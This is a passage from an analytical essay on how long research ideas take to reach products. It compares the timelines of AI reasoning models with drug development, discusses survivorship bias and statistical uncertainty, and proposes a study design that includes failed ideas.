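| Start | End | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific research that made the drug possible | The drug reaches the market | 28 |
| First synthesis of the chemical | Approval by the US regulator | 11.5 |
| First clinical testing | Approval for sale | 8.2 |

The studies cover different sets of drugs, so the comparison is rough, but the longest average is about 3.4 times the shortest. The corresponding ratio for reasoning models is about 3.5 (101 months to 29). The close match is a coincidence, but the wide range in both fields suggests that the problem isn't peculiar to AI.

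Individual cases also vary widely around these averages. The drugs in the 28-year average took between 11 and 67 years. Morris and colleagues conclude that searching for a single average is probably futile and perhaps not even desirable. *How long does biomedical research take?*, a later paper on the same problem, adds that researchers have paid little attention to where the delays occur.

The assumed lag can change a spending decision. One British study estimated that the health benefits of heart disease research gave a return of 9% a year, assuming a 17-year lag. The return would have been 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag.

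### An idea published in December 2026

Suppose someone publishes an important new idea in December 2026, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach a product. The table adds five of the measured lags to that date.

| Start event that gives the lag | Months | Forecast release |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 29 | May 2029 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 31 | July 2029 |
| Users' step-by-step prompts | 50 | February 2031 |
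| Written algebra solutions | 88 | April 2034 |
| Adaptive computation time | 101 | May 2035 |

The forecasts run from the middle of 2029 to the spring of 2035. Two people could differ by about six years just because they chose different papers as the beginning of language-model reasoning, even if they agreed about the new idea, the state of AI and everything OpenAI did.

We can roughly check these lags against the other papers in the same history. A 31-month lag would have put a product in October 2018 for Graves's paper and in December 2019 for the algebra paper, but nothing like o1 appeared in either year. A 101-month lag would put the release for chain-of-thought prompting in June 2030, almost six years too late.

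Every lag ends with the same product, so comparing them isn't an independent test, but it does show that a forecaster needs to find out whether people can try a new idea on existing models. People could do that with the two ideas from 2022, while those from 2016 and 2017 had to wait for large language models. I would start from the shorter lags for an idea that improves an existing model straight away. If the idea depends on better hardware or a new kind of model, I would estimate that wait separately and add it.

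### How much can one success tell us?

Even if everyone agreed on the start date, reasoning would still be a single case. A simple calculation shows how little a single case establishes. Suppose the lags of different ideas follow an exponential distribution, a standard model of waiting times in which short waits are common and very long ones are rare. The forecaster doesn't know the mean lag, m. Under this model, 90% of all lags fall between 0.0513 × m and 3.0 × m. An observed lag of 31 months is therefore compatible with any mean in the range

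31 / 3.0 ≈ 10 months to 31 / 0.0513 ≈ 604 months

which is to say, from under a year to about 50 years. Real lags may vary less than this model assumes, in which case the range would be narrower. But one observation can't tell us how much they vary.

Reasoning is also a case that people study because it worked. Suppose ten promising ideas are published in the same year. Two reach products after 3 years, one after 5 and one after 8, while the other six have not reached any after ten years. The average lag of the successes is 4.75 years. A forecaster who quotes only that figure for a new idea leaves out the most important fact, that at this rate the idea has only a 40% chance of release within a decade.

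Failures are hard to add to the record because fewer people write about them. NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering, worked with the research institute SRI on case studies of innovations that failed in the market after 2000. They had to rely mainly on press reports because academic papers tend to cover successes.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a failure. Project Hindsight studied only successes, partly for this reason. Its report mentions the Navaho missile, which never entered service but produced much technology that other projects used. Similarly, no product is known to use adaptive computation time, but the scratchpad team cited it as a precedent for their work.

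As of October 2026, an idea published in January 2022 can have a completed lag of at most 57 months. An average of only the 2022 ideas that have already reached a product will therefore look short, however slow the rest turn out to be. Long histories like Brooks's are prone to overstating the lag, because historians have a reason to keep looking for older precursors of a famous technology.

### The idea may already be in print

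The second step of the argument for long timelines, that nobody has had the missing idea yet, is the hardest for me to accept. Important ideas rarely look important when they first appear. Someone in December 2022 who thought that language models needed a new method before they could reason well, and who assumed a lag of 31 months from that date, would have forecast July 2025. But STaR had already been public for eight months, and o1-preview came out in September 2024.

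For an idea that already exists, the forecaster should subtract its age:

remaining time = lag − age of the idea

If the missing idea was published in October 2024 and is now two years old, a 31-month lag leaves 7 months until release, in May 2027. A 101-month lag leaves 77 months, until March 2033. This subtraction only works for ideas that eventually succeed, and nobody yet knows whether latent reasoning, for example, will.

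### Can the lag get shorter?

Lags can change. The average time from clinical testing to approval for US drugs fell from 8.2 years in a 1991 study to 7.5 in a 2003 study by the same researcher. The pandemic brought a much bigger change. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written while the first vaccines were still in development, asked whether the familiar 17 years could become 17 months. Regulators authorized the first vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Even here the start date is debatable, because the developers relied on years of earlier work on related viruses and on vaccine technology.

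AI might shorten its own lag by doing some of the research. How much this would help depends on what takes up the time. If a fraction f of the lag is work that AI can do s times faster, then

new lag = old lag × (1 − f + f / s)

If AI did half of the work five times faster, the 31-month lag would shrink to 31 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 18.6 months. The idea from December 2026 would then reach a product around July 2028, a year earlier. If AI did that half instantly, the lag would still be 15.5 months.

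The other half might consist of training runs, safety tests, and waiting for enough chips or, as with reasoning, for a better base model. A rise in the share of research done by AI wouldn't by itself show that ideas are reaching products sooner, because researchers could write their code in an afternoon and still wait as long as before for the training run to finish. Better evidence would be several new ideas in a row that went from paper to product faster than comparable earlier ideas did.

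### What a sound estimate would need

A reliable estimate would start from a list of ideas drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. Stern and Simes did this for medical research, in one of the studies that Morris and colleagues review. They took projects that an Australian hospital's ethics committee had approved between 1979 and 1981 and checked in 1992 which had been published, so their sample included the failures. Projects with positive results typically took 3.9 to 5.7 years from approval to publication. For those with negative or inconclusive results, the typical range began at 6.9 years and had no upper end, because so many had never been published. The study measured the lag to publication rather than to use, but the same design would work for products.

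For AI, someone could take all the papers at one large conference in 2018 that proposed a new way to train or run a model. For each paper, they would measure the time from its first appearance online to the day customers could first use a product that relied on the method. Ideas that hadn't reached a product would stay in the data with a lag of "at least eight years", and standard statistical methods can handle such incomplete observations. The result would be a curve showing the share of ideas in use after one year, two years, five years and so on, which is much closer to what a forecaster needs than an average.

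The researchers would also have to write down what counts as an idea before starting. Project Hindsight shows that this can work reasonably well. Two of its teams independently studied the same torpedo, using a shared definition of an event. One team found almost 40% more events than the other, but its list included about 90% of those on the shorter list. The two lists gave much the same picture of who had paid for the work and who had done it.

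The end dates would be harder to determine for AI than for torpedoes. The Pentagon could send its teams to the contractors' files, but AI companies seldom disclose which published methods their products use.
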